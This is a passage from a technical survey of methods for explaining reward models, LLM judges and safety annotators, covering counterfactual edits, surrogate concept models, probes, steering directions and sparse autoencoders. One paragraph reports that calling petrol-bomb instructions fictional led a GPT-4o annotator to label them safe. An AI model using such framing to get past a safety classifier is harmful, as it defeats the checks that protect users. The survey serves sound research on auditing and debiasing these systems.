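*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains why a reward model preferred one particular answer to another, which an average effect doesn't show. The method edits the two answers and checks whether the preference flips. Suppose the studio's reward model scores one refund answer 2.0 and another 1.4. Deleting the refund deadline from the first answer lowers its score to 1.1, which flips the preference, so this edit is called a *counterfactual*. Making the first answer less polite lowers its score only to 1.8, which doesn't flip the preference, so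 this edit is called a *semifactual*. In this comparison, the deadline mattered more than politeness.

For each pair of answers, the researchers had GPT-4o make the preferred answer worse and the rejected answer better along 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. To keep the changes small, GPT-4o first picked out the words relevant to an attribute and then edited around them. On two datasets of short answers, the method found preference-flipping edits for both the preferred and the rejected answer in 69% and 80% of comparisons. On a dataset of much longer answers, it did so in only 33%. Edits made without a specified attribute did so in at most 26% of comparisons.

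Repeating this over many pairs gives a flip rate for each attribute. In one check, using GPT-4o to make an answer more harmful most often flipped the preferences of the reward model trained on data about harmful requests. But flip rates also depend on how close the scores were before the edit. If the rejected refund answer had scored 1.9 instead of 1.4, the less polite edit would have flipped the preference too. Jiang and colleagues also rewrite each answer only once, so their edits can include the side effects that RATE was designed to remove.

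In the most useful example, two reward models both scored an answer that declined to give out private information about a phone number above one that tried to find the number's owner. The first model's preference flipped when GPT-4o changed the preferred answer's sensitivity to private matters, informativeness, manner, relevance or assertiveness. The second model's preference flipped only for changes to sensitivity or informativeness. An accuracy check would have scored the two models the same on this pair, although the second model's choice had a better basis.

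The edits also revealed a fault in the second model. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the model rightly preferred an answer that avoided the question, but it scored that answer higher after GPT-4o edited it to be disrespectful to the user. The researchers found the same preference for disrespectful edits in two larger reward models.

### Training a model to propose explanations

People and language models came up with the 15 attributes in advance, and some are vague. "Engagement" could mean a question at the end, a joke or an exclamation mark. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose more specific reasons and used edits to check them.

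The explainer receives a prompt, two answers, and which answer the reward model scored higher. It lists possible reasons for the higher score, such as "breaks the solution into ordered steps". To test each reason, another model adds the feature it describes to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the reason is correct, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. Reasons that pass both tests are used as good examples, and an equal number of other reasons are used as bad ones. The researchers then train the explainer to prefer the good examples. After training, it can propose reasons for a new pair without any edits.

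Requiring both edits to work gives some protection against the typo problem. If the rewriter fixes typos each time, the fixes raise the score in both tests. This makes the test that adds a feature easier to pass and the test that removes it harder, so fixing typos alone can't make a false reason pass both.

On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, 38–48% of the trained explainers' reasons passed both tests. The rate was 35–38% for GPT-4o's reasons and 19–23% for attributes from the list by Jiang and colleagues. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass. The trained explainers did better than the alternatives, but more than half of their reasons failed at least one test, so a developer should treat each reason as unconfirmed until she has tested it with the edits.

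From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, He and colleagues listed six features they suspected the model rewards even though they only make an answer look better without improving it. Two of these were repeating the user's own details back to them and stating uncertainty precisely. In their example of the second, "with roughly 80–90% confidence" is added to "You can expect around 70% accuracy", though nothing in the question supports the added figure.

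To test whether such findings are useful, they added the suspect features to the worse answer in pairs that people had already judged, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. On a test of resistance to superficial features, this raised the score of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. For all three reward models, 60–70% of the improvement would have come from extra data of any kind.

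### Searching for preferences nobody suspected

Each edit tests a property that a person or a model has proposed. The studio could use RATE to correctly measure the effects of politeness, length and spelling on the score and still learn nothing about the effect of dialect. RewardExplainer proposes more properties to test, but only from differences it finds between two existing answers.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automated the search for properties that nobody had thought to test. The researchers studied Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a major public ranking of reward models. A language model read sampled answers with their scores and suggested properties that high-scoring answers seemed to share. The researchers didn't tell it they were looking for biases, because it might have repeated the ones it already knew. Other models then wrote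 versions of each answer with and without the property. Both versions were rewrites, so any general tidying from rewriting would affect them equally, much as in RATE.

A property counted as a bias if it raised the reward model's score on average while Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, preferred the version with the property less than half the time. The search kept the most promising properties, had a language model propose variations of them, and tested again. The history of one finding shows why the variations matter:

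| Step | Property | Average change in score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This line of investigation began because one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. The first two guesses were wrong, since both properties lowered the reward model's scores, but they led to one that raised them. A developer probably wouldn't put triple spaces on a list of properties to check.

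On questions about made-up events, the search also found a more worrying preference for answers that included a brief, unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers then tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with inventions only about 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a 93% chance that the answer with inventions wins.

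The search produced 17 candidates, and 10 held up on questions it had not used. They came from only 7 of the 20 topics the researchers tried, so there are probably others. Some preferences apply only to certain kinds of question. For example, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with lists on how-to questions, but not in general.

Because the judge decides what counts as undesirable, the search can't find a bad preference that the judge shares. It also can't easily find a property that is rare in the sampled answers. Wang and colleagues tested the search by building known preferences into a reward model and checking whether the first round of suggestions included them. It often did, even when they added a lot of random noise to the scores. Success depended heavily on how common the property was, and was highest when many of the answers had it and many did not.

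*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) looked for unsuspected preferences in LLM judges by comparing the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with those of people. The models were more likely to prefer answers that emphasised concreteness, measurability and empathy, while people tended to value flexibility and uncertainty. These are patterns in choices between existing answers, so they could have the same problem as the reviews with typos. Testing whether empathy itself affects the judges' choices would require editing the answers.

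The studio could run a similar search by giving a language model a few hundred messages with their labels and asking what the ones labeled toxic have in common. If only two or three of those messages were in the dialect, the model would probably miss the pattern. Drawing equal numbers of messages from each region where people play the game would make the model more likely to find it.

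## Recovering an annotator's rules from its labels

Testing an annotator with edits means running it again on new text. A studio that has finished labelling already has 100,000 examples of its annotator's behaviour. It can use them to fit a *surrogate model*, a simple, readable model that imitates the annotator. This gives the studio a global explanation without paying for more labels, even if the supplier has withdrawn the annotator. But a surrogate can't establish causes by itself, because it learns anything that correlates with the labels.

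### Turning texts into concepts

Oesterling and colleagues call their surrogates Annotator Policy Models. Each one predicts the label from a list of the concepts in a text, such as "weaponry" or "drug acquisition", and ignores the exact wording. In their first tests, the annotators were five language models that labelled chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. The concepts came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, in four steps:

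1. GPT-4o reads the texts and lists every word or phrase relevant to safety.
2. An embedding model encodes each phrase, and a program drops near-duplicates, meaning phrases with a cosine similarity above 0.8.
3. The program groups the remaining phrases, and GPT-4o names each group. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.
4. The embedding model compares each text with every concept. A function called sparsemax sets the weaker similarities to zero, and any concept still above zero counts as present. On average, a text has about ten.

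The researchers wanted the concepts to record only what a text mentions, so that any difference between two surrogates would come from how the annotators weigh the same facts. Some concepts, such as "firearms" and "vaccination", do this, but "toxicity", "unacceptability" and "offensive content" are judgments about the text. On WildGuardMix, a second safety dataset, "offensive content" had the largest weight in the surrogates for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B. This explains little about how either model decides that an answer is unsafe, because calling its content offensive nearly restates the label.

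### Weights and rules

Oesterling and colleagues fit two kinds of surrogate to these concepts. One is a logistic regression, which adds the weights of the concepts present in a text to a constant called the bias and converts the total into a probability. They don't allow negative weights, so a concept can only make the label "unsafe" more likely, and a text with no relevant concepts stays "safe". They reason that people call a text unsafe because of something in it, but don't call it safe because it mentions a harmless topic such as food.

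Suppose the bias is −2, "weapon" has a weight of 1.5 and "instructions" has a weight of 1.0:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \text{sigmoid}(-2 + 1.5 \times \text{weapon} + 1.0 \times \text{instructions}).$$

| Concepts present | Total | Probability of "unsafe" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.0 | 0.12 | Safe |
| Instructions | −1.0 | 0.27 | Safe |
| Weapon | −0.5 | 0.38 | Safe |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.62 | Unsafe |

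The other kind of surrogate is a set of rules joined by "or". A rule applies when all its concepts are present, and the surrogate labels the text unsafe if at least one rule applies. The example above would need only the rule "weapon AND instructions".

Real surrogates are longer. The one for GPT-4o on BeaverTails has 16 positive weights, of which the largest are "weaponry" (1.33) and "substances" (1.19). In its rule version, one rule is "weaponry" alone, which applies to 13.2% of the texts, and another is "relationship building AND drug acquisition", which applies to 0.4%.

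Some rules are misleading if read literally. On WildGuardMix, the rules for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B mark any text about vaccination as unsafe. Only 0.5% of the texts are about vaccination, and those may well contain misinformation. A developer who read only the rule might conclude that the models are biased against vaccines.

### How closely the surrogates match

The table shows how often each surrogate predicted its annotator's label on held-out texts. The researchers used only the part of BeaverTails about drugs, weapons and banned substances. The last row is for surrogates fitted to the human labels that came with each dataset.

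| Annotator | BeaverTails, weights | BeaverTails, rules | WildGuardMix, weights | WildGuardMix, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | 74% | 77% |
| Qwen2-7B | 73% | 71% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 73% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| Human labels | 90% | 91% | 76% | 77% |

The study's headline claim of more than 80% accuracy holds for three of the five language models on BeaverTails and for none on WildGuardMix.

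These figures also need a comparison with always guessing the more common label. Oesterling and colleagues don't provide one, but their other results allow a rough estimate. On WildGuardMix, the rules for Qwen2-7B gave the wrong label for 21% of the texts and missed 52% of those the model had marked unsafe. The missed texts can't outnumber the total errors, so the model marked at most 0.21 / 0.52, or about 40%, of the texts unsafe. Always answering "safe" would therefore have matched the model's labels at least about 60% of the time. If the model marked fewer than 21% of the texts unsafe, always answering "safe" would have been more accurate than the rules.

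The surrogates did learn something. Their AUC, which here measures how well they rank unsafe texts above safe ones, was well above the 0.5 a constant guess would score. For the five language models, it ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on BeaverTails and from 0.80 to 0.83 on WildGuardMix.

Even a surrogate with high fidelity can miss the one rule a developer needs to know about. The biased annotator from earlier makes all its mistakes on dialect messages. A surrogate that applied the studio's policy perfectly would match 92% of this annotator's labels, more than any surrogate in the table, but would not reproduce the dialect bias. The developer should therefore read a sample of the messages where the surrogate and the annotator disagree. Here, all of them would be harmless messages in the dialect.

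### Planted rules and edited answers

Oesterling and colleagues tested whether surrogates can recover a known rule by giving GPT-4o extra instructions to create two artificial annotators. "Alice" was told to treat weapons as safe, and "Bob" to treat drugs as safe. The surrogates recovered this difference from the labels alone. Every concept found only in Alice's surrogate concerned drugs, and every concept found only in Bob's concerned weapons.

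This was an easy test, because the planted rules covered whole topics in a dataset about drugs and weapons. Real annotators are more likely to differ over borderline cases. A harder test would plant a rule that affects only 1% or 2% of the texts.

The researchers also tested the surrogates by editing answers that the annotators had marked unsafe. They gave GPT-4o the surrogate and the concepts present in each answer, and it made a small edit meant to reverse the surrogate's prediction. If the surrogate had identified what determined the annotator's label, that label should change too. The edits changed a large proportion of the annotators' labels from unsafe to safe, and the surrogates' predictions matched the annotators' labels on most of the edited answers.

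One edit turned advice on shipping a bomb into advice on shipping a gift. Almost any annotator would change its label after that, so the result doesn't show that the surrogate captured anything specific to this annotator. Edits guided by a different annotator's surrogate would make a useful comparison. If they worked just as well, the test would provide little evidence about individual annotators.

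Another edit left instructions for making a petrol bomb unchanged but added a note calling them fictional. GPT-4o, acting as the annotator, then marked the answer as safe. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a failure of the editing, but it also shows that calling dangerous instructions fictional can lead the annotator to mark them as safe. Their surrogates can't represent this effect because no concept in them can make a text safer.

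### Comparing two annotators

Any two of the five language models gave different labels to 10–20% of the BeaverTails texts. Oesterling and colleagues look for the causes of these differences by comparing the models' surrogates and listing the concepts or rules that only one of them uses. But each surrogate mislabels 17–29% of the texts, often at least as many as the two annotators label differently, so a rule that appears in only one surrogate may come from the fitting rather than from a difference between the annotators.

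Suppose two annotators would label every text identically, but a developer fits a surrogate to each using a different batch of texts. Each surrogate matches its annotator on 81% of new texts. If the surrogates' errors are unrelated, they will disagree with each other on 2 × 0.81 × 0.19, or about 31%, of new texts, even though the annotators never disagree. Surrogates built from the same concepts will share many errors, so the real figure should be lower, but probably not zero.

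A developer can measure artefacts in surrogate rules by splitting one annotator's labels into two random halves and fitting a surrogate to each. Any rule that appears in only one of these surrogates is an artefact. If the surrogates of two different annotators differ by no more rules than these two do, the difference needs no explanation beyond such artefacts.

She can also fit a single surrogate directly to the disagreements. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) describes one such method, DeltaXplainer. It marks each input as 1 if two models disagree and 0 if they agree, fits a small decision tree to those marks, and keeps only the branches that predict disagreement. This avoids comparing two separate approximations, each with its own errors.

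The studio could apply the same idea to its annotator and the gold labels from its audit. All 80 disagreements among the 1,000 audited messages are in the dialect, so a tree that could use the concept "dialect" would need only one branch. But someone has to put that concept on the list, and a developer who doesn't suspect a dialect bias has no obvious reason to add it. Oesterling and colleagues' list includes "informal language", which might pick up part of the pattern, but they asked GPT-4o only for phrases relevant to safety.

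### Why people disagree about safety

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to human labels from DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They wrote a new list of 54 concepts, including some that described what the user and the chatbot were doing, such as "model: changing the subject". They fitted a set of rules to each person's labels and compared each set with rules fitted to experts' labels.

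They describe three sources of disagreement, each with its own remedy:

- *Mistakes about the task.* Some people marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot had replied safely. They were supposed to judge only the reply. Clearer instructions could fix this.
- *An ambiguous policy.* Some people thought it was unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without correcting the user, or to ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts accepted both, but the policy didn't clearly address either. Its writers can decide what they want and say so.
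- *Different values.* Groups of people may disagree about what is harmful even when they understand the task and the policy. The developer then has to decide how to take account of those views, and rewording the policy won't settle the matter.

For the third source, the researchers fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by ice, and the chatbot answered kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. The Millennial group's rules marked this as unsafe, while the older group was more likely to accept it. The researchers make no causal claim about age or any other group identity.

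They recognise that such a difference could be an artefact, and propose a measure called the unique rule contribution. For groups A and B, it is

$$\text{URC}(A,B) = \frac{\text{disagreements where a rule unique to A applies and no shared rule does}}{\text{texts that A marks unsafe and B marks safe}}.$$

"Disagreements" refers to the same set of texts in the numerator and the denominator. If there are 40 of these texts and A's unique rules alone apply to 24, the score is 0.6. The researchers report that unique rules consistently applied to texts on which the groups differed. Where the score was low, as in comparisons of White raters with other groups, the unique rules were often just different ways of describing texts on which both groups agreed.

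The measure catches some artefacts but doesn't check how often the rules apply when the groups agree. If A's unique rules also applied to 60% of the texts on which the groups agreed, the score would still be 0.6, but the rules would explain nothing about the disagreement. Rules fitted to only 350 conversations can also describe individual conversations rather than general patterns. One rule unique to the college-educated group combined four concepts, and the study illustrates it with a single exchange about drinking tea for a cough. A stricter test would compare how often the rules apply to agreements and disagreements in conversations not used to fit them.

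They did check the stability of the weights by refitting the logistic regressions 1,000 times, each time on 80% of the data. The weights changed little, except for a few in the surrogates for racial groups, which had less data. This suggests the weights are stable, but the group comparisons rely on the rules.

### Explanations with a "because" and a "despite"

In Oesterling and colleagues' surrogates, nothing can count in a text's favour. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, include the reasons on both sides. Their method CLoVE explains one label at a time. In their example, an LLM judge wrongly marked a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful:

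1. A separate language model lists concepts in favour of each possible label, such as "cutting off heads" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. LIME, the word-deletion method, finds the words that pushed the judge towards each label. These were "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. Another language model checks the concepts against those words and drops any that the words don't support.

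The explanation is that the question is harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads DESPITE the culinary context. The DESPITE clause suggests an exception that a developer could add to the judge's definition of harm.

Gajcin and colleagues claim to verify that the concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but none of their three steps changes a concept and reruns the judge. They only use a language model to check whether the concept fits the words that LIME picked. LIME's choice of words may depend on how the judge responds to broken sentences.

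The second method, GloVE, merges many of these explanations into a global policy. It groups similar concepts that support the same label, and a language model suggests broader names for each group. A tool called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept implies each name. GloVE picks the name that the most concepts imply, merges those concepts under it and repeats. Throughout, it keeps the links between the "because" and "despite" concepts.

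A final rule might be "harmful IF weapon-making request DESPITE video-game context". GloVE applies a rule like this only if the text contains the "if" concept and at least one "despite" concept. Taken literally, the rule wouldn't apply to a request to make a real weapon with no mention of a game, so another rule would have to cover that request.

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on two LLM judges built to detect harmful content, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. They compared it with GELPE, an older method that fits a decision tree to important words. The table gives each method's fidelity.

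| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE had higher fidelity on six datasets and tied on one. For LlamaGuard, GELPE had higher fidelity on five, though by only two to four points on four of them. On LlamaGuard's BeaverTails labels, the two methods had equal fidelity, but GloVE had an F1 of 0.70 and GELPE only 0.16, because GELPE got most of its matches by answering "harmless".

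Gajcin and colleagues don't report how well a constant guess would do, but their test of GloVE without FactReasoner gives a minimum. On LlamaGuard's OpenAIMod labels, the resulting rules had an F1 of 0.0, so they correctly predicted virtually none of the "harmful" labels, yet they reproduced 73% of all the labels. Always answering "harmless" would therefore have matched LlamaGuard at least 73% of the time, compared with 56% for the full method in the same test.

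The highest scores deserve similar caution. LlamaGuard marked most of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests as harmful, so a surrogate that always answered "harmful" would also score well there. Two of the F1 scores for Granite Guardian also can't be right as given. With a fidelity of 95%, F1 can't be higher than about 0.97, but the study reports 0.99 for SimpleSafetyTests.

Gajcin and colleagues present GloVE's stability under rewording as a strength. When they surrounded the OpenAIMod texts with unrelated material, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. This stability might make the rules better at detecting harm, but they explain Granite Guardian less well, because a faithful surrogate would have reproduced its new mistakes.

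### Principles behind preferences

The same approach can explain preferences. In *Constitutional AI*, a language model used written principles to choose between answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the choices and looks for principles that would reproduce them.

In the method of Findeis and colleagues, a language model reads each pair of answers with the recorded choice and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant. By default, the method drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest by the number of recorded choices they match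 minus the number they contradict. To test the final list, Findeis and colleagues give it to a language model and measure how often the model's choices match the recorded ones.

That test means little if the language model would have made the same choices without the list of principles. On human preferences from the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o did about as well without the list. The researchers therefore reversed every preference and inferred a new list from 65 pairs. On 65 other pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices with the new list and 27% without it. This is much better evidence that the list held information about the data, though it left about a third of the choices unexplained.

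The principles can also expose biases. Findeis and colleagues tested principles that looked undesirable on about 13,000 human preferences. Preferring the answer with a numbered list predicted 73% of the AlpacaEval choices it applied to, and 62% of those in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public. They warn that such principles may only correlate with the choices, and that several different lists of principles may fit equally well.

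A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them. If one favours brevity and another favours detail, the language model has to weigh them for each pair, and the list won't show how it did so. *Democratic ICAI*, a follow-up that gathers competing reasons from a debate between invented personas, argues that single-pass explanations miss much of the nuance in complex choices.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a regression to combine the reasons and show their relative importance. They convert both answers in each pair into numerical embeddings and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then describes each difference using about four of 32 features. GPT-5 names each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. A smaller version of GPT-5 uses the name to predict the feature's direction in up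 to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard names that don't predict it reliably. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

This separates what a dataset could reveal from what the annotators preferred. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the choices can't show whether the annotators value politeness. The studio can check for this before paying a judge to compare answers.

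Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a black-box reward model. They captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The researchers also compared the features with reasons annotators wrote for 5,000 choices. At least one active feature matched the written reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

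In Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), the strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of those refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. It scored 46.2% on a set of safety tests, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels. Guessing would score 25%. Its other abilities stayed about the same. For a developer, this is stronger evidence than a high fidelity score, because the explanation identified which labels to change and changing them had the intended effect on the reward model.

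A feature's name can still be misleading. In another dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, so the annotators were probably rejecting off-topic answers. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise answers that emphasise sustainability even when it is relevant.

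Most of this evidence comes from human preferences, but both methods need only the answers and the recorded choices, so the studio could also apply them to an LLM judge's choices.

### Language models explaining language models

All of these methods except DeltaXplainer use language models to propose, name or detect concepts. In Oesterling and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o produced the list of concepts, edited the answers and served as one of the annotators. GPT-4o may fail to list a concept that strongly affects the labels.

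A more serious problem arises if the concept detector shares the annotator's bias. Suppose the studio's list includes "hostile tone", and its detector marks as hostile the same 9,000 of the 10,000 dialect messages that the biased annotator marks as toxic. The detector is correct on the rest of the chat. The surrogate will then contain the rule "toxic if the tone is hostile". The surrogate's fidelity will be close to 100%, and the rule will look like the studio's own policy. Fitting the surrogate to more labels won't reveal the bias, and neither will a second detector that reacts to the dialect in the same way.

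People can break this circle by checking the concepts themselves. If the detector finds a hostile tone in 30,000 messages and 8,000 of those are harmless dialect messages, a random sample of 200 flagged messages should contain about 53 of them. Checkers who understand the dialect would recognise these as harmless, so the studio doesn't need to suspect a problem with the dialect beforehand.

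## Reading the annotator's internal activations

A developer who has the annotator's weights can examine what the model computes to produce a label, whereas a surrogate only imitates the annotator's labels, using concepts that somebody else chose. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for that token, called an *activation*. The activation just before the label contains much of the information that determines the label.

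Developers can record a model's activations only if they run the model themselves. A company that rents out a model through an API normally returns text, sometimes with token probabilities, but not activations. Studying an open model instead may not help much, because an explanation that fits a small open model may exaggerate the faults of the rented one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, measured how seven LLM judges react to irrelevant negative cues, such as a note that an answer came from an outdated model, but read the activations of only three open ones. The cues lowered the average score by 0.85 points on a ten-point scale for one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, and by 0.36 points for the closed model GPT-4.1.

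### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a logistic regression that predicts some property from an activation h:

$$P(\text{property}) = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b).$$

The developer collects activations for examples with and without the property, then uses them to fit the weights w and the constant b. This doesn't change the annotator.

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) used probes to predict whether a judge would change its choice if two answers swapped places. The four small open judges they tested changed their choice on 32–50% of 534 pairs. The probes used only the activation just before the first verdict, and ranked flipping pairs above stable ones with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.85. A baseline that used the judge's stated confidence, verdict scores, choice and the answers' lengths had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.78. The judges agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of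 stable pairs but only about half of the flipping ones, so a studio could use such a probe to decide which comparisons to repeat or send to people. Shaik and colleagues didn't measure how much work this would save.

A successful probe shows that the annotator's activations contain the information, but the annotator may not be using it. If the studio trained a probe to recognise the dialect from those activations, it would probably succeed with any model that reads the dialect well, including one that labels text in the dialect fairly.

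*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found a large gap between the information in judges' activations and the verdicts they give. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the answer that looks better is usually worse, the verdicts of 50 open judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. Probes trained to predict the human labels from the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Part of the probes' accuracy came from length, since a rule based only on length reaches 80% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels.

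They also trained small student models on the judges' preferences. On one set of 80 test items from LLMBar, a student trained on a judge's verdicts scored 46.3%, one trained on a probe's choices scored 78.7%, and one trained on human labels scored 82.5%. The student trained on the probe's choices may have learned mostly to prefer short answers, because the probe in this experiment could still pick up length. Across eight benchmarks, the probes' advantage was large where length predicted the human label and close to zero where it didn't.

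### Changing an activation to test a cause

To find out whether something in an activation affects the label, a developer can change it while the model runs. Xu and colleagues did this for three of the seven kinds of irrelevant cue they studied. They compared a judge's activations for the same answer with and without a cue, keeping pairs where the cue had clearly moved the score, and estimated the direction v in which the activation had shifted. They then added a multiple of it at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual:

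$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

With a positive α, judges scored clean answers as if they contained a negative cue, and a negative α returned scores for answers that did contain the cue almost to normal. Random directions of the same size changed scores less than a tenth as much. Directions for a different cue changed scores more than random directions did, but less than half as much as the matching direction, so the directions for different cues partly overlap.

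Notes such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" had the largest effect, lowering Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points. A judge could reasonably treat that note as evidence, so not everything on the list is clearly a bias. Xu and colleagues claim only that their directions are sufficient to change scores, and leave open whether the judge normally relies on those directions when scoring.

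Mukherjee and Sitaram removed biases from AI judges. Switching off a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, reduced position bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a direction associated with length lowered their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. The judges' agreement with human labels stayed the same, so removing a bias may not improve the labels.

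Such work depends on identifying the bias correctly. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) built directions for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. One of its methods subtracts the average activation for examples without self-preference from the average for examples with it. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four well-known papers and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. A direction built from poorly chosen examples might therefore represent how hard a comparison is rather than favouritism.

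### How sparse autoencoders find features

Probes and steering directions require the developer to know what she is looking for. A *sparse autoencoder*, the kind of network Movva and colleagues used on pairs of answers, can suggest properties that nobody has named. It re-expresses an activation x as a few active features, chosen from a dictionary much longer than the activation itself. In the version that keeps a fixed number of features, this takes three steps:

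1. The encoder gives every feature a strength by computing W(x − b), where W is a learned table of weights and b a learned constant.
2. A function called TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero. This is the sparsity constraint. The result is z.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b, where each column of D is one feature's direction.

Training adjusts W, D and b to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂, without using names or labels. To name a feature, researchers collect texts that activate it strongly and ask a person or a language model what the texts have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a name as weakly supported if it rests only on such examples. A better test is whether the name can be used to predict which unseen texts will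 activate the feature, when some of those texts nearly fit the description.

To test what a feature does, a developer can switch it off by setting its strength to zero, or raise it, and see how the output changes. Simply feeding the rebuilt activation to the model also discards everything the autoencoder failed to capture, and that loss can change the label by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that keeps the missing part:

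$$x' = x + D(z' - z).$$

Here z′ contains the changed strengths. If nothing changes, x′ is exactly x.

Even this test can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route the model hadn't been using before. The test can also miss a feature that the annotator does use. In "uninstall, you trash", either "uninstall" or "trash" is enough for the label "toxic", so switching off a feature for "trash" might change nothing.

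### SARM, a reward model built on features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the autoencoder inside the annotator. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence because a reward model has to judge whole answers. They then discarded the layers above, froze the encoder, and trained the lower layers and one weight per feature on a standard set of preference pairs. The resulting model, SARM, reads the activation at the end of an answer and computes

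$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

Unlike reward models with several named criteria, this approach doesn't need separate ratings for each quality. The score also depends only on the features, so the last step has no missing part.

Suppose the studio's reward model had three features and scored two answers, A and B, to a player's question about refunds. Both give a deadline, but only A's is correct.

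| Feature | Weight | Strength in A | Strength in B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a date | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Thanks the player | 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Blames the player | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Score | | | | 0.8 | 2.2 |

B's score is 1.4 higher, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it an 80% chance of being preferred. Thanking the player accounts for 1.2 of that lead. The date raises both scores by the same large amount, so it doesn't affect the difference, and no feature measures whether the date is right. If the studio sets the weight for thanks to zero, B's lead falls to 0.2 and its chance of being preferred falls to 55%.

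A real score has many more terms. In the version of SARM built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 144 of about 49,000 features can be active at once. The lower half of the language model computes how strong each feature is, and the weights don't show how it does that.

### Names, accuracy and edited weights

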